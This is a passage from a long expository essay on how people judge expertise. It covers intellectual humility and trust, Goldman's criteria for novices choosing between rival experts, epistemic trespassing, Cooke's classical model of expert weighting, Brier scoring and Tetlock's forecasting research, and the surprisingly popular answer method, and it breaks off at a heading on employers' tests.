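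Readers couldn't check any of these figures, so going by the weight-guessing study, a more confident source should have had a clear advantage. One reason it didn't may be that readers saw only one source and weren't choosing between a statistical office that gave a range and a rival that gave a single number.

Scientists earn more trust when they seem intellectually humble, meaning that they recognise that their knowledge is limited and their beliefs might be wrong. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, ran five preregistered studies with 2,034 people. In the first study, people who saw scientists as humbler also trusted them more, but this could have happened because trust makes people see virtues. The team then described a scientist to participants as high or low in humility, and participants trusted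 the humbler scientist more. Later studies examined whether people intended to follow the scientist's recommendations and whether they sought more information. The effects did not depend on the scientist's gender, race or ethnicity.

In those experiments the researchers told participants how humble the scientist was, but a real scientist has to convey that humility. The fifth study compared ways of doing so. Koetke told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) that being open about the changing evidence on Covid-19 and the limits of their knowledge worked for scientists, but other displays of humility may not work.

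Participants also knew that the person was a scientist. They could already tell from her title that she knew the subject, so they could take her humility as a sign of her character. When a stranger without a title says "I may well be wrong about this" at a meeting, listeners may take it as a sign of how much she knows. This may be why humility helped the scientists while "I am not sure but" hurt the advisers.

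### When listeners think they already know

Whether an expert persuades people may also depend on how much those people think they know. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, asked Americans to rate their agreement with statements such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off" on a five-point scale. Participants then saw the views of 100 people and rated their agreement again. The researchers described these people as either economists or members of the public, but showed the same views in both cases. In the first study, with 204 people, participants did not move significantly further towards the economists than towards the public, although 55% said they trusted economists' opinions on such issues.

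In the next three studies, participants first had to explain how something worked, as in the experiments on zips. Their views then moved further towards economists' views than towards the public's. This happened whether they had tried to explain trade with China, recycling or how a helicopter takes off, so the researchers think a general feeling of ignorance was responsible.

Those three studies had no proper comparison group. The fifth study added one, in which participants copied out a passage of text. The people who had written explanations did not favour economists significantly more than the copyists did. Meyers and colleagues base their conclusion on all five studies together. In the table, "no explanation" combines the first study with the copyists.

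| | Movement towards economists | Movement towards the public |
|---|---|---|
| After trying to explain something | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| No explanation, as published | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| No explanation, averaged from the separate results | about 0.26 | about 0.14 |

The second row can't be right. In the published results, the groups that make it up moved 0.11, 0.13 and 0.16 points towards the public, and no average of those can reach 0.21. The third row averages the separate results, weighted by the number of responses. There, people who hadn't explained anything also moved further towards economists than towards the public, by about 0.12 points, and writing an explanation increased that difference only to 0.18. Feeling ignorant may make people a little readier to listen to experts, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

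### When a modest expert loses to a confident one

A modest expert is most likely to lose out when listeners compare her directly with someone more confident and can't easily find out which of them is usually right. Her best response is to make checking easy. In the weight-guessing study, people who paid for information and found that their adviser was accurate moved their guesses 91% of the way towards the advice. An expert can give listeners that information for free by sharing a record of her past forecasts, including the failures. She could also propose a question that events will settle within a month and ask her rival to answer it too.

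Matching a rival's confidence is a poor strategy for an expert who has doubts. She may win the argument that day, but if she turns out to be wrong, she will lose more credibility than if she had given her real estimate.

An expert who admits doubt can also avoid losing out merely because of how she words it. Suppose a client asks an engineer whether an old bridge will last another ten years, and she answers, "I'm not sure, and I only know a fraction of what there is to know about corrosion, but it will probably be fine." That may all be true, but the client hears doubt about the engineer, and "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 95%. She could instead say, "There is about a 90% chance that it will last ten years. The steel above the water is sound. Nobody has inspected the foundations since 2009, and a diver could do it in a day." Here she admits just as much uncertainty, but she also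 puts a number on the risk and explains what is unknown and how to find out.

The engineer's remark about corrosion doesn't help the client, because how much she knows about her field has little bearing on how likely this bridge is to last. She can rate her knowledge of the field if the client asks about it.

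## How a layperson can choose between claimed experts

The weight-guessing studies found that people who can't check advisers' accuracy tend to follow the one who sounds surer, so a better way to choose would help them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers the hardest case, in which a novice has to choose between two people who claim to be experts on a subject and contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that he trusts, so he can't judge whose answer is right.

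A chemist judging another chemist can compare his claims with what she knows herself. The novice is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime either, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people who claim special knowledge, partly in reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. He lists five sources of evidence:

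1. the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other claimed experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials
4. the rivals' interests and biases
5. their track records

### Arguments and fluent talk

A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how the experts debate. If one expert has an answer to every piece of evidence her rival offers, and the rival never answers hers, she probably knows more. Goldman puts less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those too.

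A simpler check is whether someone responds to objections at all. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines a man who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A palaeontologist describes a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The man then repeats that there are no such fossils. Even someone who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered her. But this check would miss a false reply that did address her evidence, such as a claim that two of the animals were reptiles.

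Checking whether a claimed expert replies to objections catches only people who don't bother to reply. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Judging experts by how they debate also puts modest ones at a disadvantage, because saying "I don't know" leaves a point unanswered.

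People can also sound knowledgeable without being able to do the work. In *Rethinking Expertise* (reviewed in *American Scientist*, 2008), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise lets someone take full part in an activity, for example by running experiments, while interactional expertise only lets them talk about it as its practitioners do.

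Collins himself is an example of the second kind. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), although he couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which he and a physicist answered the same seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell from the answers who was who. Seven of them couldn't tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

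In 2015 he repeated the test with eight new questions and more kinds of people. Without knowing who had written each answer, the markers gave it one to four points, so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
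| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Someone who marked at random would give everybody about 20 points, and the two social scientists in the last column did roughly that. Two people is a small sample, but two physicists from other specialities hardly did better, giving an average of 22 to the gravitational-wave physicists and 18 to each of the other groups. If physicists can't tell who knows another branch of physics, a layperson has little chance of doing so from how people talk.

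Interactional expertise is genuine, though, and a person who has it may be a good guide to a field. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of peer review and specialist journalism. But it fades without regular contact. In 2015, Collins gave his own answers 28 points and the physicists gave them 25. He was sure that the physicists had wrongly explained why a detector should be underground, but the accepted explanation had changed since he learned it. A novice couldn't have spotted that mistake but could have asked Collins how recently he had worked closely with physicists.

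### Counting heads

Goldman shows that when two experts disagree, asking what other experts think may not help a novice choose between them. Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing the followers repeat it, even though they are right as often as he is.

The reason is a matter of probability. Let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. When a second person, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds that H is true by

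P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is false)

If Y would agree with X whether or not X was right, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The table uses invented numbers. In it, the novice starts out thinking H is as likely to be true as false, then hears that X, who is right 80% of the time, believes it.

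| Second person who agrees | Ratio | Chance that H is true |
|---|---|---|
| A follower who always copies X | 1 / 1 = 1 | 80% |
| Someone who copies X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 | 80% |
| A colleague who checks X's reasons, and agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 45% when X is wrong | 0.9 / 0.45 = 2 | 89% |
| An expert who works independently and is right 80% of the time | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 94% |

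A small group of experts can outweigh a large one if its members reached their conclusions independently. Suppose that three experts who are each right 70% of the time independently reach the same conclusion. Eleven people disagree with them, but ten of those are copying the eleventh, who is right 80% of the time. The three then have a 76% chance of being right. Goldman accepts that a novice can go by numbers when nearly all the experts agree and the novice has reason to think they check one another's work. But he says the numbers are far more often fairly even, and then the novice learns little from counting.

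Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about copied opinions isn't true in general, and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion could, for example, be evidence about the person copied. If an excellent mathematician adopts all of a colleague's views on a problem, her choice suggests the colleague is good. The calculation above leaves this out because it assumes the novice already knows how reliable X is.

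A novice may also be unable to tell whether experts are copying one another. Levy points out that people who deny climate change often accept that most scientists disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to "groupthink". All scientists rely on colleagues for data and methods they can't check themselves, and the right amount of reliance differs between fields. Levy thinks only someone with real knowledge of a field could judge whether its members rely on one another too much.

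A layperson can more easily check who is being counted. Anderson's example is the Oregon Petition, which rejected the scientific consensus on global warming and claimed 31,072 signatures in 2008. Only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and about 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a subject related to climate. Scientific American sampled 30 of the signers who claimed such doctorates and found one active climate researcher, and six people who said they wouldn't sign again.

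### Credentials and experts outside their field

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A diploma is therefore only as trustworthy as the field that awards it. Astrologers could examine one another rigorously, but their diplomas would show a novice only that the holders knew a lot about astrology.

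Even a credential from a sound field can mislead when its holder makes claims about another field. The leading example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless work. Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when someone passes judgment in a field but lacks the evidence that its experts have, or the skills to interpret it.

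Someone who knew only that Pauling had a Nobel Prize would have trusted him, but might have hesitated after asking what it was for. Anderson's ranking of scientific expertise takes into account the field in which a person is qualified. It places scientists with doctorates in other fields only a little above people with a science degree. Specialists trained in the relevant field rank higher, and the highest ranks go to people who regularly publish research in it, especially those whose work their colleagues build on.

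Ballantyne doubts that general reasoning skill usually carries over to a new field, though trespassers often assume it will. In one study he describes, Brazilian children could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street but couldn't solve similar problems on paper in a school setting. In another, historians and school pupils interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the pupils, so expertise in a neighbouring field helped, but less than expertise in the field itself.

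Boundaries between fields aren't always as clear as the one between chemistry and medicine. What killed the dinosaurs is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, so almost anyone who answers it confidently is trespassing on another field. Ballantyne advises such people to learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or stop giving confident answers. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers accept, but must also know whom to defer to and how.

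Ballantyne says that experts can see well what is known and unknown in their own fields, which is close to the argument that expertise brings modesty. But he expects trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their fields, to be confident, because people who know little about a field often can't see how little they know, as Kruger and Dunning argued. If he is right, a scientist may be careful in her own field and reckless in another, like the craftsmen Socrates questioned, so a chemist's caution about chemistry is no reason to trust her about vitamins.

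### Interests

Manufacturers of vitamin C paid for Pauling's campaign, and a layperson can see why that matters without any knowledge of medicine. Goldman regards evidence of such interests as some of the easiest for a novice to find. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may arise because companies sponsor research on drugs they expect to do well, but a novice would still be right to read company-sponsored studies more cautiously.

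This evidence is less useful when both rivals have something to gain, and rivals can hide their own interests or falsely attribute interests to each other. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If they do, a novice won't find an unbiased specialist to consult.

### Claims that anyone can check later

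Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, but if the novice can't judge an expert's answer today, it isn't clear how he could judge her earlier answers.

His solution is that a layperson can be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Almost nobody alive in 2000 could tell whether it was true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly must have a way of knowing that other people lack. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

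Success is more convincing when it is unlikely to come from luck. A doctor choosing among thousands of medicines is unlikely to pick an effective one by chance, whereas a guess about whether a share price will rise has about an even chance of being right. A record of correct share forecasts is also easy to fake. A swindler could write to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall, and then repeat this each week with only those who got the correct forecast. After ten weeks, one person will have received ten correct forecasts in a row. A novice therefore needs to see all of an adviser's forecasts, including those sent to other people.

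Once a novice has verified a few experts, he has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend. But he often has no track record to check. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses, and he calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Fields that only experts can judge

Some fields may never produce results that a layperson can check. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if it does. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because laypeople can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. In a "subtle" field, outsiders can't tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

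Laypeople have more reason to trust a subtle field, one they can't judge directly, if an obvious field depends on it. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field a cognitive island if no obvious field depends on it. He considers morality and the arts the most likely examples, and says high finance may have been close to one before the mortgage crash because outsiders found it so hard to check.

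On a cognitive island, people can judge experts only by using their own ability in the field. Someone with a little ability can still find a better guide. If a friend keeps giving her arguments that she comes to recognize as better than her own, she has reason to think the friend understands more. But someone whose judgment is badly wrong will choose advisers who share his mistakes, and their agreement will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

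Listening to everyone equally may not lead a layperson to the truth. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this approach led people towards the truth only if confident people were more likely to be right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

### Trying the checks on a real dispute

Anderson is more hopeful about scientific questions that matter to the public. She asked whether someone with a high-school education could use a web search to decide whom to believe about global warming. The first lasting result was Wikipedia's article, which led to surveys of experts, statements by 32 national academies of science and lists of dissenters. Without knowing any climate science, the searcher could find that 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed, in one of the surveys, that human activity contributed significantly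 to it. A Reuters Institute (2026) paper for journalists includes Anderson's criteria for choosing experts.

Many people didn't find the answer even though they could have. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed that most scientists think the world is warming fell from 65% to 50%. Anderson blames misleading news reports, Americans' tendency to live among people who share their politics, and the influence of values on whom people trust. She describes an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. The table gives the share who agreed that an author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

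| Participants' values | Author said the risk was high | Author said the risk was low |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and community | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchy and individual freedom | 23% | 86% |

The credentials were equally strong in every case, so these people were judging the expert by the conclusion. This is a problem for all five of Goldman's sources, because a novice who already dislikes an answer can usually find fault with whoever gives it.

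Levy goes further and argues that the criteria work only for people who already trust the right sources. Anderson's searcher has to trust Wikipedia, or at least the surveys it cites. Someone who believes scientists are conspiring would take the same page as evidence of how far the conspiracy reaches. Levy would therefore try to improve the sources people already trust rather than look for a method that works for everyone.

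### A modest adviser and a confident one

Suppose a couple ask two tree surgeons whether the old oak leaning towards their house is safe. Nora says that the tree is probably sound, but that she can't be sure how much of the trunk is hollow without measuring it. Carl says that the trunk is rotten, that the tree must come down this month, and that he has never been wrong in thirty years.

If the two argued in front of the couple, Carl might well win, since Nora would concede that she wasn't sure. He says any tree surgeon in the county would agree with him. The couple can test this by consulting a third one without repeating what Carl said, so that the opinion is independent. They can also ask whether Carl's qualifications are in diagnosing diseased trees or only in felling them. His firm would earn a large fee for felling the oak, and Nora's would earn a smaller one for measuring it, so both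 have a financial interest.

Carl's record is hard to judge because once he has felled a tree, no storm can show whether it would have stood. But anyone can look at the stump and see whether the tree was hollow. The couple could ask some of his past customers what they saw, as long as Carl doesn't choose which ones.

When Nora says she doesn't know, the couple can't tell whether she is right about where her knowledge ends. Perhaps nobody could judge this trunk from the outside, in which case she knows the limits of her knowledge and Carl doesn't. Or perhaps a better tree surgeon could tell by tapping it with a mallet, and Nora's doubt reflects her lack of skill. She may also be hedging so that nobody can blame her later. She would say the same thing in all three cases, so her modesty doesn't settle whom to trust, despite the popular advice in the Connors Institute's *Spotting Real Expertise*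 that people who admit when they don't know something are more likely to know it when they say they do.

The couple can ask the third tree surgeon whether anyone could tell from the outside if the oak is rotten. Goldman distinguishes the main questions in a field from questions about the state of the evidence, and experts who disagree about whether the oak is rotten may still agree about how to find out. The couple could also ask Nora and Carl whether removing the oak would make the clay under the house swell and crack the walls, which is partly a question for an engineer. If Carl answers confidently without any training in soils, the couple can see that he has gone beyond his field, even though they know nothing about clay. If Nora sends them to an engineer, she has recognised one limit of her knowledge, but that is only weak evidence that she understands trees, because a cautious beginner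 would do the same.

You can tell whether someone knows the limits of her knowledge only from many of her answers. The couple could judge this better if they saw how each tree surgeon's last 20 diagnoses turned out.

| | Diagnoses given as certain | Of these, correct | Diagnoses given as doubtful | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 12 | 11 (92%) | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| Carl | 20 | 15 (75%) | 0 | – |

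Nora and Carl were each right 15 times out of 20, so someone who counted only correct answers would think them equally good. But Nora told eight customers she was unsure, so they knew they needed a further test, whereas Carl gave no warning of any of his five mistakes. Twenty diagnoses are too few to rule out luck, and private customers seldom have even that many. An institution can collect more by asking advisers questions whose answers it already knows.

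Nora has named a measurement that bears directly on whether the oak is safe. The couple can pay somebody else to take it, so they don't need to work out which of the two is the better tree surgeon.

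## How institutions test claimed expertise

A government department that needs advice about an animal disease can test its advisers before it listens to them, but more often it goes by reputation. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested the common expectation that the most highly regarded experts are the most accurate. It observes that people typically define experts by their qualifications, track record and experience.

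### Reputation and test scores

In 2010 Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people from fields such as epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants ranged from near-novices to people with decades of experience. They briefly described their training and current role, then each privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's topic.

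The participants next estimated the answers to five to ten factual questions. The researchers knew the answers from unpublished experiments and official databases. In most workshops, participants then discussed one another's estimates and answered again. In the last column below, a positive figure means that people whose peers rated them higher gave more accurate final answers.

| Workshop | People compared | Self-rating and peers' rating | Peers' rating and years of experience | Peers' rating and accuracy |
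|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

People agreed closely about who the experts were, even in workshops where most of them were strangers and had only a one-minute introduction to judge by. But none of the correlations between their ratings and accuracy was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that ranks are a poor guide to performance.

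That is a little harsh. The groups were small, and with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant. The risk analysts' correlation fell just short. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted by size, is about 0.18. At that level, someone who always trusted the more highly regarded of two people would pick the more accurate one about 56 times in 100. Five to ten questions are also a crude measure of accuracy, which lowers the correlation. So reputation is probably some evidence of accuracy, though weak.

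Most people in the workshops rated themselves slightly lower than their peers rated them. This modesty shrank as status rose, and the older, better-qualified people came closest to their peers' view of them. Self-ratings also rose with status in every workshop, as they did among the Swedish academics, so low self-ratings would have been a poor way to identify experts.

Discussion improved the average accuracy of all six groups. Afterwards, each group's average estimate was about as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member, or more so, except among the risk analysts, whose most highly regarded member did slightly better. An institution that can't tell which of its experts is best can therefore do quite well by averaging all their estimates. A method of testing experts is worth using only if it does better than this average.

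### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

The best-known attempt to improve on a simple average of experts' judgments is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It weights each expert according to her answers to seed questions, whose correct answers the tester knows or will soon know.

The model's users include the World Health Organization, which wanted to know how much disease comes from each kind of food. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed question has an answer that is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later, so they can't look it up. They are expected to give a sensible range, not the exact answer.

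For each question, an expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. For example, an epidemiologist estimating how many salmonella cases a national laboratory will confirm next month might answer 200, 340 and 600. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the number will be below 200, a 45% chance that it will be between 200 and 340, a 45% chance that it will be between 340 and 600, and a 5% chance that it will be above 600.

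If she is well calibrated, ten seed questions should on average put 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 answers in the four intervals. The model measures how far the actual split departs from this:

L = 2 × Σ nᵢ ln(nᵢ / eᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of answers that fell in interval i and eᵢ is the number expected there. An empty interval adds nothing. The tester compares L with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the p-value is the expert's calibration score. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. These are the scores for some possible splits of ten answers:

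| Answers in each interval | L | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The split in the top row gets the highest possible score for ten answers. The expert in the bottom row was 90% sure that each range contained the answer, but eight of the ten answers fell outside. All ten answers fell inside the ranges of the expert in the fourth row, but she always guessed too low.

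The second row shows a weakness. That expert's ranges caught every answer, perhaps because they were absurdly wide, and she still scored 0.55. The model therefore also measures informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the expert gave to interval i (5%, 45%, 45% or 5%), and bᵢ is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, one who says 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who says 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

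An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her informativeness. Suppose Farah gives the widest of those three ranges with the 1, 4, 4, 1 split, Lena gives the middle one with the 2, 3, 3, 2 split, and Tom gives the narrowest with the 4, 1, 1, 4 split. Their products are 0.46, 0.12 and 0.000009, so Farah gets about 80% of the weight, Lena 20% and Tom practically none. Tom's informativeness is three times Farah's, but calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so they affect the weights far more.

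The tester then uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the questions that matter. Often the tester also gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a set threshold.

Self-ratings play no part in these tests. When two critics wrote that a study of future sea-level rise had weighted experts by their own estimates of their expertise, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”* that the questionnaire had asked for self-ratings but they had not used them in the analysis. They add that, in the long run, the scoring rewards experts for stating what they believe. Feigning certainty lowers an expert's calibration score, while hedging out of politeness lowers the score for informativeness.

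### How well the weights work

One early test compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and his colleague Goossens found the teachers significantly better on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness. The teachers gave narrower ranges than the students, and their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

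Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and the performance weights scored higher in 44. But according to the 2022 paper, they judged the result by the model's own formula and on the same seed questions that had set the weights, so it is weak evidence that performance weights would do better on new questions.

A fairer check is to set the weights with some seed questions and test them on others. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether two invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie, reports that performance weights did somewhat worse on the held-back questions but still beat equal weights. There is also good reason to expect equal weights to do badly, since Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* found that fewer than a third of the individual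 experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

Giving nearly all the weight to the best-scoring experts seems to lose the advantage of weighting by performance. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes a simulation in which eight invented experts answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. Plain performance weights reduced a standard penalty for poor ranges to between 0.81 and 0.87 times the penalty under equal weights. When the simulated tester optimised the weights, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the advantage mostly vanished. Real experts may behave differently, but the result makes sense because a single expert's errors can't be offset by anyone else's answers.

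A more basic difficulty is the small number of questions. Lena's 90% ranges contained the right answer to only six of ten questions, yet her score of 0.10 would pass the usual 5% test. At the same rate over 20 questions, her score would fall to 0.006. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's criticism that ten seed questions can't establish whether an expert is calibrated. They say that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two calibrations would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than a busy volcanologist will make.

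The seed questions also have to resemble the question the experts are being consulted on. A volcanologist who can give good ranges for next month's tremors may not know how to give one for the chance of an eruption this century. She would still score very well on the seed questions, and nobody would find out for decades whether that score was relevant.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting tournaments test people on the events themselves. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, her score is the average of

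(p − o)²

over all her forecasts, and lower is better. This is the penalty on which the moderate stock adviser narrowly beat the extreme one. Suppose that 30 of 100 possible events happen, and three people forecast all of them:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only how common such events are | 30% every time | 0.21 |
| Informed and well calibrated | 60% for 40 events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the rest, of which 6 happen | 0.15 |
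| Equally informed but overconfident | 90% for the same 40 events and 0% for the rest | 0.19 |

The overconfident forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones as well as the well-calibrated one, but her overconfidence loses her most of the benefit of that skill.

The score also removes the reward for posing. If someone believes that an event has probability p but says q, her expected penalty is

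p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

so it is smallest when she says what she thinks. A forecaster who believes 70% loses an extra 0.04 by saying 90% to impress a client, and exactly the same by saying 50% to seem humble. A self-rating out of ten has no such property.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied this kind of scoring to experts on world affairs. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living and gave him tens of thousands of probability estimates over about two decades. On average, specialists forecast no better in their own area than well-informed outsiders, and simple rules such as "the recent trend will continue" did better than either. Events the experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. The experts journalists consulted most were especially overconfident.

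Tetlock found something like modesty in the better forecasters. People who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and were readier to change their minds. But this is modesty about a theory, and someone can have it while still thinking they know a lot.

From 2011, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The questions covered topics such as elections and conflicts, and most closed within a year. Each year the organisers picked out the most accurate 2%. If these people had just been lucky, they would have dropped back towards the average the following year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next at about 0.65, and say that around 70% of the top group kept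 their places. Past accuracy was a much better guide here than reputation was in Burgman's workshops, although the two studies scored accuracy differently.

Scores are comparable only when people forecast the same events, since anyone can get a perfect score by predicting sunrises. A more serious limitation is the time it takes to test long-range forecasts. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. He and his colleagues later checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve long-range forecasts in one subject but not in a related one, and a ministry would have had to wait 25 years to find out which.

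### The surprisingly popular answer

Cooke's model and the Brier score work only if someone eventually knows the right answer. Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that doesn't require this, which he described in *Nature* in 2017 with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

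Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many Americans say yes, because it is the city they have heard of, but the capital is Harrisburg. With invented figures, suppose 65% say yes and expect 85% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know about Harrisburg, but they also know that it's a common mistake, so they too expect most people, say 70%, to answer yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

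0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 70% = 80%

but only 65% actually say it. "No" gets 35% where people predicted 20%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is right.

The method finds expertise through metaknowledge. People who know the truth can often see why others would get it wrong, while people who make the common error have no reason to suspect that anyone disagrees. Confidence doesn't separate the two groups nearly as well, since someone who has never heard of Harrisburg can be certain that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and dermatologists' judgments of whether skin lesions were malignant. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

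The method can fail when experts show false consensus, like the top grammar students who thought their classmates had done nearly as well as they had. If the 35% assume that everybody learned about Harrisburg at school and expect only 20% to say yes, the average prediction falls to 62%. "Yes" is then the surprisingly popular answer by three points, so the method selects the wrong answer.

Cranks can also fool this method. Suppose 5% of people think the moon landings were fake and expect 10% to agree with them, while everyone else guesses that only 2% believe it. The average prediction is 2.4%, so "fake" is more popular than predicted. The method can't distinguish a well-informed minority from a deluded one if both know they are in the minority.

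The method doesn't require known answers, so it may be useful in fields without early feedback. But the researchers could only show that it worked by testing it on questions with known answers. And if a whole profession shares a mistake, there is no informed minority to identify.

### What employers can learn from tests

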